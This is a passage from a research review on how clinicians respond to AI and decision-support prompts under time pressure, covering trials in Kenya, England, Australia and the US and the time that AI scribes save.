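The raw percentages slightly favour clinicians without the tool, but the odds ratio is below 1, which favours those with it. The most likely explanation is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The researchers randomised individual clinicians across the whole network, and some clinics ended up with most of their patients in one group. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, compared with 401 and 1,088 at Zimmerman. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was.

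A made-up example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher in the tool group because three quarters of its patients attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. This is known as Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in the Penda trial largely avoids it by accounting for which clinic each patient attended. It also accounts for differences between clinicians, so that a few with unusually many failures do not dominate the result.

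The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is still imprecise. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model makes the clinics look more alike by pulling each estimate towards the overall average.

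### An emergency department where use declined

Use of Penda's first tool grew over eight months of training and encouragement, but doctors used SHAKED, a decision support system that combines several LLMs, less over time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study of 1,138 patients in the emergency department of a large hospital, where doctors in one unit had access to SHAKED and those in a parallel unit did not. Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, so bad advice does not seem to have been the reason.

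The study also found that the odds of a doctor opening SHAKED fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour she had been at work. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for half her patients at the start of a shift would open it for only about a fifth four hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue and argues that clinicians drop optional software to protect their speed when the department fills up. That fits the prediction that clinicians will neglect tools that run on request, but hours at work measure both tiredness and time pressure only indirectly. Late in a shift, doctors may also have fewer new patients to assess and more existing ones to hand over, which would give them less reason to ask for advice.

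Time in the shift also does not explain why use of SHAKED fell from week to week, because each week presumably had a similar mix of early and late hours. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth opening. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Ignoring a tool when it adds nothing is a sensible way to save time. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, so the decline in use did not obviously slow the service.

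### Cancer prompts in Australian general practice

Future Health Today, a system designed for Australian general practice, includes prompts much like the one in the knee consultation. Every night it searches a practice's records for blood results that can indicate undiagnosed cancer: anaemia or low iron, a high platelet count, or raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA). When a GP or nurse opens the record of a patient with one of these results, a prompt recommends symptoms to review or tests to order.

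*Implementation of a Quality Improvement and Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Chima, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned general practices to receive either prompts about cancer or a module on kidney disease. After 12 months, 76% of patients with abnormal results had received the recommended follow-up in practices with the cancer prompts, compared with 70% in the others. After accounting for differences between practices, the gap was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), so the trial did not show that the prompts helped.

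Hurried GPs may have closed the prompts, but the researchers could not check this because their data on how people used the software were too incomplete for the analysis they had planned. It is just as plausible that GPs did not need the prompts, since they followed up 70% of patients without one. AI Consult had far more room to improve care at Penda, where reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of visits without it.

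There is better evidence that practices neglected the parts of the system that took extra time. Most used only the prompt, which GPs described as easy to use. They made little use of a separate web page listing every patient who needed follow-up, because they had to log in, review the list and recall patients one by one. The researchers invited staff from all 21 practices with the cancer module to hour-long online teaching sessions, and two to nine people attended each. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when practices were short of staff and busy with vaccinations.

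Some GPs had reason to doubt the prompts they did see. The software flagged platelet counts above 400, but some laboratories treat anything up to 450 as normal. A GP could therefore see a cancer prompt for a count of 420 that the laboratory had reported as normal. Research supported the lower threshold, but a GP who did not know that might reasonably think the software was wrong. Checking would have meant looking up the evidence during the appointment.

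### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Two reviews of Penda's records come closest to counting both neglect and deference in the same clinics. In the randomised trial, physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult and how clinicians responded to them.

| Reviewers' judgement | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
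| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Clinician's response justified | 284 |
| Clinician's response not justified | 716 |

Clinicians wrongly following unsafe advice could account for at most 42 of the 716 unjustified responses. At least 634 were responses to advice that the reviewers had rated safe and appropriate. In nearly all of those, the clinician's mistake must have been to ignore the advice or act on only part of it.

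However, the reviewers set a high standard. Even if they faulted all 232 clinicians who did not follow the advice, they must also have faulted at least 484 who followed it partly or fully. They might have judged a clinician's response unjustified if she ordered only one of two recommended tests, though she had read the alert and acted on it. Reviewers working from notes could also miss good reasons for a decision, such as a patient who could not afford the second test. In an 11-minute consultation, a clinician may have time to carry out only part of the advice. The researchers did not record why clinicians responded as they did.

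The other review covered Penda's earlier, on-request tool. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the longest type of answer. Almost all the answers agreed with local guidelines, but in 62% of visits the clinician changed nothing in response. The physicians judged that in 118 visits the tool had fully or partly removed a risk in the clinician's original notes, and that in 548 visits a risk remained.

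Deference to bad advice was less common overall, but when the tool gave bad advice, clinicians often followed it. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers, and clinicians appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, or 58% altogether. Follow-up found that no patients had come to harm. The 58% may be too high, because the main problem in some of the 115 answers was that the tool omitted an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who had also missed that diagnosis and changed nothing would appear to have followed the tool.

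Neither review counted omission errors, in which a clinician misses a problem because the software did not flag it. The rollout study suggests there were many opportunities for such errors, since reviewers found a treatment error in about a third of visits that ended with a green response on treatment, and a diagnostic error in about a fifth of those that ended with a green response on diagnosis. Some clinicians may have stopped thinking when they saw the green tick, while others would have made the same mistake without it. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors overall, so any false reassurance caused fewer errors than the alerts prevented.

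Among the mistakes that the reviews did count, neglect outnumbered deference by at least 15 to one for the red alerts, and by about eight to one for the earlier tool if every remaining risk counts as neglect. Much of that imbalance arises because most of the advice was right. Suppose a clinician tosses a coin to decide whether to follow each of 100 alerts, of which 92 are right and four are wrong. On average she will ignore 46 right alerts and follow two wrong ones, although she has no leaning towards either mistake. The Penda clinicians could therefore have been poor at recognising bad advice even though they neglected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

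## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Penda's records show how often clinicians followed or ignored advice, but not why. Interviews and surveys can supply reasons, and they are the main evidence on whether clinicians feel that an algorithm limits their freedom. The interviews closest to the knee consultation come from ERICA, a large English trial of automatic cancer prompts.

### Cancer prompts in English practices

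Burns, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) describe the ERICA software in *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*. It estimates a patient's risk of six cancers: lung, bowel, kidney, bladder, ovarian, and oesophageal or stomach. The estimates combine basic details about the patient with test results and symptoms that staff have coded in the record. When the risk of any one cancer reaches 2%, the software shows a prompt with the percentage. The designers set this trigger below the 3% threshold for urgent referral in national guidance to give GPs a chance to ask about other symptoms. GPs can also open a symptom checker, add what the patient tells them and recalculate the risk.

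The trial planned to give the software to half of 530 practices and compare how many cases of the six cancers each half caught early. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), gives December 2025 as the planned publication date and still listed no results in November 2025, a year after the study ended. The NHS already encourages practices to use such tools, although Burns and colleagues found no clear evidence that they work in primary care.

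The researchers invited 70 GPs who had the software, and 18 agreed to be interviewed for about half an hour each. These volunteers were probably keener on it than most. GPs who had stopped looking at the prompts had little reason to take part, so the study may understate how often GPs ignore them.

### A safeguard that often repeats what the GP knows

The GPs liked the idea of protection against missing a cancer, and one called the software "part of our working armoury". Burns and colleagues note that it protects the doctor as well as the patient. But none of the 18 GPs described a cancer they would have missed without it, according to the *ERICA Interview Schedule* (2025), a supplement with further quotations. This is weak evidence against the software, because at a risk of 3%, a GP would need to see prompts for about 33 patients, on average, to meet one with cancer, and might already have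 suspected it.

Many prompts were about problems GPs had already dealt with. For example, the patient was waiting for a hospital test, or had anaemia because of long-standing kidney disease. One GP complained about flags for patients whose platelet count had been high five years earlier but normal every year since. Another often checked prompts about blood in the urine and found that the practice had already treated an infection and confirmed that the bleeding had stopped, which felt like "doubling work". These GPs had good reasons to dismiss the prompts, but they had to spend time checking the patient's record first.

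The software also depends on which symptoms GPs code. They tend to code those they already consider important, so a prompt is more likely when the GP is already thinking about cancer. One GP said there was no way that colleagues were regularly coding diarrhoea. If a hurried GP records loose stools as free text, or not at all, the software cannot count them. It may then show no prompt for the patient who most needs one, and a GP who is reassured by the lack of a prompt could make an omission error.

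Some GPs thought the prompts would be more useful to other doctors, such as those who trained before the national guideline on suspected cancer changed in 2015 or who rarely see the same patient twice. They may have been right that the software added little to their knowledge. Abel (2026), in *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog*, recalls that researchers at Exeter, the university behind ERICA, mapped which symptoms predict cancer, and that their findings contributed to the revised guideline. A GP who knows the guideline well is therefore using much of the same evidence as the software. But a GP may still forget the guideline during a consultation about another problem, and few people can judge how often they forget.

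Lack of time sometimes decided whether a GP acted on an alert. One GP described seeing a risk of one or two per cent and thinking, "I don't have time for that right now". Another had started to switch off repeat alerts for particular patients, which the software allows, but stopped because of a worry that one of them might come back with something obvious. This was a defensive choice, and it left the GP with more prompts to dismiss.

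### A third party in the room

The GPs experienced the software as a third participant in the consultation, with its own priorities alongside the patient's reason for coming and anything the doctor wanted to raise. One said it felt like having "three heads on suddenly", because she had to consider what the computer, the patient and her own judgement each suggested. She also wondered who would be responsible for the decision. Another had ignored the prompt and dealt with what the patient had come for, and said doctors had "had enough" of additional tasks.

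The complaints about time and autonomy are hard to separate here. A GP with 20 minutes could deal with both the patient's knee and the software's prompt, but with ten she has to put one of them first, and either choice leaves her with less control over the consultation than she would like.

One GP objected that if prompts made referral a reflex, the job would no longer need a doctor, because an administrator could refer everyone whose risk reached 3%. The GP added that a doctor who ignored such prompts would usually be right. Among 100 patients with a 3% risk, a doctor who refers nobody is right about 97 and misses three cancers, while referring everybody finds those three but sends 97 people for tests they turn out not to need. The guideline recommends referral anyway because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary test.

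A GP who draws the wrong lesson is unlikely to learn otherwise from experience. Burns and colleagues point out that most patients at the threshold do not have cancer, whether or not the doctor refers them, so GPs get little feedback on their decisions. A GP who dismissed 20 prompts, each for a patient with a 3% risk of cancer, would have a 54% chance of missing no cancers.

Some of the discomfort came from how the prompt appeared. One GP preferred software that responds only after the doctor enters a concern, because it "still puts the clinician in the driving seat". That design keeps the GP in control of the consultation, but it works only if she thinks of cancer first, so it would not help the patient with the sore knee.

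### Who should see the percentage?

GPs disagreed about whether to tell patients their percentage risk. One thought patients had a right to know it because "it's their risk", and felt that explaining it shared the responsibility for what happened next, but disliked the extra time this took. Most preferred to talk about the symptoms and test results behind the prompt. They thought patients would misunderstand a percentage or worry about it, and one tried not to get "nailed down" by figures.

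This reluctance is partly about professional autonomy. If a GP thinks an old ulcer explains the blood count but the patient has already heard "3%", she has to argue against that number. If she keeps the number to herself, she can follow or reject it without explaining her decision, and she saves a few minutes. But the patient then cannot tell her that he has already had the test, or that he would rather have it than wait.

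### Felt time and measured time

Fletcher, Burns and colleagues' *Cancer risk assessment tools on GP consultation workload*, a second analysis of interviews with 18 ERICA GPs, reports that the GPs expected the prompts to add work or disrupt consultations and found that they did. They often described their existing workload in the language of war. Whether they attended to a prompt depended on how pressed they already were, their experience, their emotions and the patient in front of them.

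Thirteen ERICA practices also supplied appointment data, so clinicians' complaints about time can be compared with recorded consultation lengths. Fletcher, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* that consultations with a prompt lasted 3.96 minutes longer on average (95% confidence interval 3.45 to 4.47), after adjusting for factors such as the time of day and whether the GP saw the patient in person. That is a large share of a ten-minute appointment. The prompts probably did not cause all of the difference, because patients with possible signs of cancer would take longer to assess anyway.

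Half-day sessions with at least one prompt were 5.9 minutes longer than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 13.4). Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the prompts did not increase workload over a session, which goes further than their data allow. Judging by their practice figures, sessions with prompts had about 1.8 such consultations each. Nearly four extra minutes per consultation should have made the session seven minutes longer, which is close to the observed 5.9 and well within the confidence interval. They also found no sign that GPs shortened the consultations that followed a prompt. The data are at least as consistent with GPs finishing seven minutes late as with GPs making up the time.

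Prompts appeared in only about one session in ten, so the extra time was not a daily burden. GPs may remember it as one because an unexpected mention of cancer takes effort and causes worry, and appointment logs do not record either.

Clinicians have long given lack of time as a reason for not using decision support, usually without measurements of how long it takes. Fletcher, Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Workload and workflow implications*, reviewed 87 studies from general practice and primary care and found that most reported how long clinicians thought the software took. In a Dutch study of stroke-prevention advice, GPs' main reasons for not opening the recommendations related to lack of time. Australian GPs who tried a cancer calculator in simulated consultations thought that reassuring an anxious patient might make them overrun by 20 to 30 minutes, several times the difference in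 the ERICA practices.

When researchers measured the time taken, the results sometimes contradicted what clinicians said. About half the users of an American system for children's clinics said it slowed the clinic down, but informal timing in one clinic showed no significant delay. Canadian doctors complained that software for ordering scans responded too slowly, although it took less than a second. They had more reason to complain about the whole process, which took up to two and a quarter minutes.

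Feeling slowed down can still change behaviour. Fletcher and colleagues cite an American survey in which more than 84% of doctors said they ran over 20 minutes late at least some of the time. Doctors were less likely to respond to alerts when they were running late. This evidence is self-reported, but it directly supports the prediction that haste leads to neglect. Doctors who worry about time may also be right to do so. In an experiment with simulated patients, a diagnostic tool did not lengthen consultations for GPs as a whole, but the 13 who had expressed concern about time took 15.5 minutes with it and 13.5 without.

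### Alerts that doctors ask for

Clinicians object less to software when they have chosen it. For *Barriers and facilitators to the adoption of electronic clinical decision support systems*, Ford, Edelman and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 GPs about decision support, using an imaginary tool for detecting early dementia as an example. Some GPs felt that such tools implied doubt about their skill. "We think we're better than computers," one said, and another called this arrogant. The same group welcomed reminders about routine tasks, such as the urine test and eye check that a patient with diabetes needs.

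One of them described an alert that almost everyone followed. The GPs had asked for a reminder to offer pregnant women the whooping cough vaccine, and because they wanted it, they "all took really good notice of it". The alert interrupted them just as a cancer prompt would, but they had agreed in advance that the task was worth doing, and nobody needed to investigate a patient's history to decide whether the alert was right. In Freidson's terms, the doctors kept control over the content of their work even though the software prompted their next step.

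Whether an alert is used also depends on who receives it. *Adoption, acceptance, and use of a decision support tool*, an interview study from the Australian trial of cancer prompts, reports that practice nurses made little use of the prompts because they did not think acting on the recommendations was part of their role. A practice that wants to save doctors' time by sending prompts to nurses would first have to agree that nurses may act on them.

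Patients with several long-term conditions put the most pressure on a short appointment, because guidelines usually cover one disease at a time. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues asked 20 GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in the English Midlands to consider such a patient. Most discussed Janet, a fictional woman who needed an antidepressant that would not interact with her other medicines or worsen her other illnesses. They first explained how they would choose one, then considered using an AI tool that compared the options.

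They were optimistic that AI could make such decisions safer, but set conditions. The tool would have to save time, fit into existing systems and show the reasons for its recommendation, and an experienced clinician would have to make the final decision. These conditions can conflict, because reading the reasons for each recommendation and weighing them against Janet's circumstances may take as long as the tool saves. A clinician who skips that step to save time is not really making the final decision. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in health care, so their answers show what they would want from a tool rather than how they would use one under time pressure.

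### When other people can review the decision

A GP who closes an ERICA prompt is unlikely to hear about it again unless the patient turns out to have cancer. American doctors who prescribe opioids face closer scrutiny. Most states require them to check a state database of controlled-drug prescriptions. Many of these databases include NarxCare, commercial software that turns a patient's prescription history into scores from 000 to 999, one of which estimates the risk of an overdose. If the doctor prescribes despite a high score, the prescription goes into the same database, which licensing boards can search, as can the police under conditions that vary by state.

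Long before NarxCare existed, doctors in the United States were telling researchers that fear of investigation made them cautious with opioids, so the score cannot be the only cause of their caution. But it gives a doctor who disagrees with it something specific to explain. Suppose a patient's score is high because several surgeons treated her after a car crash. A doctor with enough time can read the hospital letters, phone one of the surgeons and record why the score is misleading. A doctor with five minutes left can either prescribe without that record or refuse. Refusing may leave the patient in pain or withdrawal, but it is easier to justify to a reviewer.

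Fear of scrutiny and lack of time therefore both make clinicians more likely to defer here. When nobody else monitors a cancer prompt, lack of time makes it easy to close the box. The way an organisation reviews decisions may matter as much as the software. The fall in unresolved red alerts after Penda began ranking its clinicians also suggests this.

### What clinicians can report about themselves

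Doctors are the best source on whether they felt rushed, whether a prompt seemed to undermine them, and whether they ordered a test partly to protect themselves. Researchers could not learn these things from a record of clicks. The ERICA interviews show that some GPs experienced a loss of freedom, but the sample of 18 volunteers cannot be used to estimate how common this was. One of the reports was second-hand, from a GP who said a colleague felt that the software undermined her decisions.

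The interviewers' questions may have shaped some answers. The *ERICA Interview Schedule* suggested emotions such as "frustrated, annoyed, relieved, confident", asked whether the prompt was sometimes an annoyance, and invited GPs to talk about "prompt fatigue". One of the two interviewers was a practising GP, which probably encouraged GPs to speak frankly but may also have made it easier to complain about a shared burden.

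Doctors are much less reliable when reporting whether an algorithm changed their decisions. The interviewers asked GPs whether their referrals had gone up or down, but a GP can't know what she would have done without the prompt. She may think it only confirmed a suspicion that it in fact raised, or credit it with a referral she would have made anyway. Penda's clinicians, for example, praised the first tool but often changed nothing after reading its advice.

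### How many doctors use AI for clinical decisions

The largest survey of UK GPs on this subject is Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, written with the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of 2,108 GPs, 598 (28%) said they used AI in their clinical work. Of the 597 who listed their uses, 28% (about 167 people, or 8% of everyone surveyed) used it to support clinical decisions. More used it for notes (57%), professional development (45%) or administration (44%).

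An older survey cited by Cooper and colleagues found that a fifth of 1,000 UK GPs used generative AI in clinical practice, but differences in wording make the two surveys hard to compare. The Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey found nearly the same overall rate of AI use in the UK as the Nuffield Trust did, and a higher rate among American primary care doctors (37.5%). These rates include doctors who use AI only to write notes, so the share who see an algorithm's advice when deciding on care is much lower.

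Fifteen per cent of the GPs in the Nuffield Trust survey used AI tools they had found themselves, including 4% who also used tools from their practice. Finding their own tools is a form of professional autonomy, but it also means that a practice may not know which tools its doctors use. GPs in deprived areas were less likely to use AI than those in affluent ones (27% compared with 35%). If doctors took up AI mainly because they were overworked, we might expect the opposite, although practices in poorer areas may also have less money and time to introduce it.

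Most GPs had the same worries whether or not they used AI:

| Concern | GPs who do not use AI (%) | Users of practice-provided AI (%) | Users of AI they found themselves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional liability | 89 | 80 | 80 |
| Lack of regulatory oversight | 88 | 78 | 74 |
| Clinical errors | 83 | 69 | 70 |
| Privacy and data security | 82 | 69 | 69 |

Users worried less about clinical errors than non-users. Using the tools may have reassured them, or GPs who were already less worried may have been more willing to try them. In all three groups, more GPs worried about liability than about errors. A doctor worried about liability might check the AI's advice more carefully, avoid the software, or follow its advice to avoid having to justify doing otherwise, but the survey does not show which. Doctors' fear of liability is also not a measure of the actual legal risk of overruling an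 algorithm.

Focus groups for the same project suggested that GPs were testing AI for clinical decisions, so the 8% figure may soon be out of date. Anecdotally, GPs ask general-purpose chatbots to suggest diagnoses, interpret blood results and check management plans, and some go over a case with a chatbot after the patient has left. But as of early 2026, researchers had not observed or interviewed GPs to find out what they ask, how they word it, or what they do with the answers. The effect of time pressure could depend most on when they ask. A GP who asks with the patient in the room has to read the answer, judge it and act on it in what is left of the ten minutes, while one who asks in the evening can look up the chatbot's sources and, if she changes her mind, phone the patient the next day.

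## What routine records show about visit length, alerts, saved time and skill

Interviews and surveys depend on what clinicians remember and are willing to tell. Patient record systems automatically store when a doctor started a visit, what she prescribed and which alerts she closed, so researchers can study millions of ordinary visits under real workloads. But nobody assigns short visits and busy days at random, which weakens this evidence. A doctor may spend 8 minutes with one patient and 20 with the next because the second is much sicker, and she sees more chest infections on a crowded Monday in January than on a quiet Thursday in June. Haste is therefore only one possible reason why her decisions might differ between short and long visits, or between busy and quiet days.

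### Prescribing in short visits

In *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing* (2023), Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues analysed 8.1 million visits to 8,091 American primary care doctors in 2017. They timed each visit from when the doctor opened the examination screen until she closed it. They compared longer and shorter visits to the same doctor, so that differences between habitually fast and slow doctors would not distort the results. They adjusted for the complexity of the visit and for patients' age, insurance and other characteristics.

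| Prescribing decision | Share of relevant visits (%) | Change per extra minute (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate antibiotic for a cold or similar infection | 55.7 | −0.11 |
| Opioid and benzodiazepine (a sedative) together for a painful condition | 3.4 | −0.01 |
| Drug that guidelines advise older adults to avoid | 1.1 | +0.004 |

All three changes were statistically significant but small. If extra time caused the fall in antibiotic prescribing, ten more minutes per visit would lower the rate from 55.7% to 54.6%. At that rate, doctors would have to spend about 15 extra hours with patients to avoid one unnecessary prescription.

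The extra time may not have caused the fall. Explaining why an antibiotic will not help takes longer than prescribing one, so the decision may determine the length of the visit. Neprash and colleagues add that doctors with more time may record a different diagnosis, which would remove the visit from the sample.

Visit length is also a poor measure of time pressure. Visits booked for 30 minutes lasted only four minutes longer than visits booked for ten, because the ten-minute visits tended to overrun. A doctor in a long visit may therefore be further behind, and under more pressure, than a doctor in a short one. The time of day is another indicator of pressure, though it also reflects tiredness. Neprash and Barnett used it in a 2019 study of opioid prescribing, which Neprash's later paper cites among earlier research linking time pressure to some kinds of low-value prescribing but not others.

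The 2023 study did not examine whether software had advised for or against any of the prescriptions, so it cannot show whether hurried doctors followed or ignored such advice.

### Which alerts clinicians accept

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City responded to software alerts, using three and a half years of records. The clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccines and screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

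The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded, with more alerts than they can sort through and many of them useless, or they may get used to an alert, so that it loses its effect over time. The results fitted overload better. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Only one of six new reminders, for flu vaccination, became less effective after an early peak, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

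If the 30% figure holds generally, adding reminders soon reduces the total number that clinicians accept. Suppose clinicians who get three reminders per visit, close to the median in the study, accept 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. Clinicians who get four would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the fourth reminder would take up time without getting more done. This is only a rough guide, because clinicians who received more reminders may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

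Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats of it 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Many of the dismissals may have been right, as when English GPs closed cancer prompts about problems they had already investigated. Ancker and colleagues did not judge whether individual dismissals were justified.

The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence about haste, because a yearly total mainly separates full-time from part-time clinicians, and part-time clinicians may see just as many patients in a morning. The researchers had no data on time pressure within a visit.

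The timing of an alert may matter too. Most of the reminders in New York appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared then. One explained that they had opened the record for a specific purpose unrelated to the alert.

The emergency department study of SHAKED, a newer AI tool, found that doctors opened it less with each hour of a shift, but the study did not measure how often they accepted its advice. To test the deference and neglect predictions, researchers could use record systems to find how late a clinician was running and whether she accepted each suggestion, but they would also need someone to judge whether the suggestion was right.

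### How much time AI scribes save

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, could relieve time pressure without giving advice about care. The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted a scribe. It compared the change in adopters' working time with that of the other clinicians over the same period.

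For every eight hours of booked appointments, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes writing notes and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall. They may have used some of the time saved on notes for other work in the record, such as checking drafts or answering patients' messages. Primary care clinicians saved more, 25 minutes overall, or about a minute for each of 24 twenty-minute appointments. In 25 minutes, a clinician could check 12 of an algorithm's suggestions at two minutes each, as in the earlier made-up example.

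At four of the five sites, clinicians chose whether to use an AI scribe, so adopters may have differed from the rest. Only about a third of adopters used it in at least half of their visits. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* lists the study's first author as a member of an advisory board at Augmedix, a scribe company.

Randomised trials avoid the problem of self-selection, but the two that Rotenstein and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In the first, one company's scribe cut note-writing time by 9.5% and another's made no clear difference. In the second, a scribe reduced total time spent in the record but not work outside scheduled hours.

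Savings also depend on how often doctors use the scribe. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, studied 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department up to March 2026. The scribe saved 73 seconds of note-writing per patient during the shift and added nine seconds afterwards. Using it for every patient in a 20-patient shift would save about 24 minutes during the shift, but doctors used it for 18% of patients, which would save roughly four minutes.

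Clinicians may feel they save much more time than computer logs record. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The logs included only frequent users, so the two figures do not cover the same people. Still, the gap resembles the one between GPs' complaints about cancer prompts and the recorded length of their consultations, except that here the clinicians seem to have overestimated a benefit.

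### Whether patients get the saved time

A clinician can use a saved minute to talk to the patient, check a suggestion, see another patient or go home earlier. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, compared 125 scribe users at the University of Chicago with 478 non-users, weighted to resemble them. Users spent 2.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per appointment, but neither the length of appointments nor the number of visits changed. The recorded appointments averaged an hour and a half and evidently included much more than the conversation with the doctor, so an extra minute or two of talking would have been hard to detect.

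A simulation of primary care gives more direct evidence that patients could benefit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, clinicians spent 36.3% of the encounter on documentation without a scribe and 11.2% with one, and the encounters were not significantly shorter. In a ten-minute consultation, that would free about two and a half minutes for the patient. But no other patients are waiting during a simulated consultation, and in practice a clinician who is running late might use those minutes to catch up.

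In Rotenstein's study, adopters delivered 0.49 more visits a week than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81). Weekly visits fell in both groups, but less among adopters. Even half an extra visit can use up much of the time saved. A clinician with 27 twenty-minute visits a week has nine hours of appointments, so the scribe would save her about 15 minutes in the record. The extra half-visit would take about ten of those minutes, but the estimate is uncertain and it could take anything from three minutes to all 15.

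Primary care clinicians seem to have kept more of the time they saved. A clinician with 36 twenty-minute visits a week would save about 38 minutes and spend less than four of them on extra visits. The increase of 0.18 visits a week could easily be due to chance.

None of the five health systems required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe, so the results may not apply where managers expect the software to pay for itself. The extra income from visits averaged $167 per adopter per month. If a subscription costs more than that, a health system paid per visit has a financial reason to ask for more visits.

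Doctors disagree about whether patients will get the time that AI saves. At a conference reported in Health Data Management's *Doctors disagree on whether AI’s time savings will reach patients* (2026), the cardiologist Haider Warraich asked what incentive clinicians had to spend longer with patients just because other work had become faster. Warraich manages programmes at ARPA-H, an American government agency that funds health research. Carolyn Jasik of Verily Health, which develops health technology, replied that AI would bring doctors closer to their patients. But she agreed that the payment system was the problem, and predicted that some patients would pay extra for more of a doctor's time.

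Commentators writing alongside Rotenstein's study took a similar view to Warraich's. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes their warning that health systems "risk squandering the benefits of time savings" by filling the saved time with more visits. They argue that health systems should also count the money saved when fewer staff leave and clinicians avoid costly mistakes.

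More visits may be a good use of the saved time, since a patient who has waited three weeks for an appointment could gain more from it than the current patient would from another minute. But extra visits leave each consultation as rushed as before, so they do not help a clinician who lacks time to check an algorithm's advice. Clinicians seem open both to seeing more patients and to giving each one more time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, found that after 30 days with a scribe, clinicians reported giving patients more attention and were more likely to agree that they could fit in extra patients who needed to be seen urgently. The share reporting burnout also fell, from 51.9% to 38.8%.

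### Errors in the notes

Scribes can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent content, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review published in November 2026. Much less is known about how often they do so in routine care than about how much time they save. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reviewed six studies of scribes in use and found that researchers had seldom examined transcription errors or fabricated content. Notes also became longer in some of the studies, which gives the clinician more to check. In Stanford's emergency department, however, they became shorter.

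A clinician who quickly checks a good draft and one who signs it unread both spend less time on notes, so their time logs can look the same. Doctors in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies, so some of the time that scribes save may come from clinicians skipping checks they ought to make.

An error in the note can also affect software that relies on it, such as Penda's AI Consult. If a scribe leaves out a patient's remark about losing weight, the software cannot flag it. A good scribe might instead help the software by recording symptoms that a hurried clinician would not have typed.

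### Detecting growths without AI

Clinicians who regularly work with AI might also become worse at working without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

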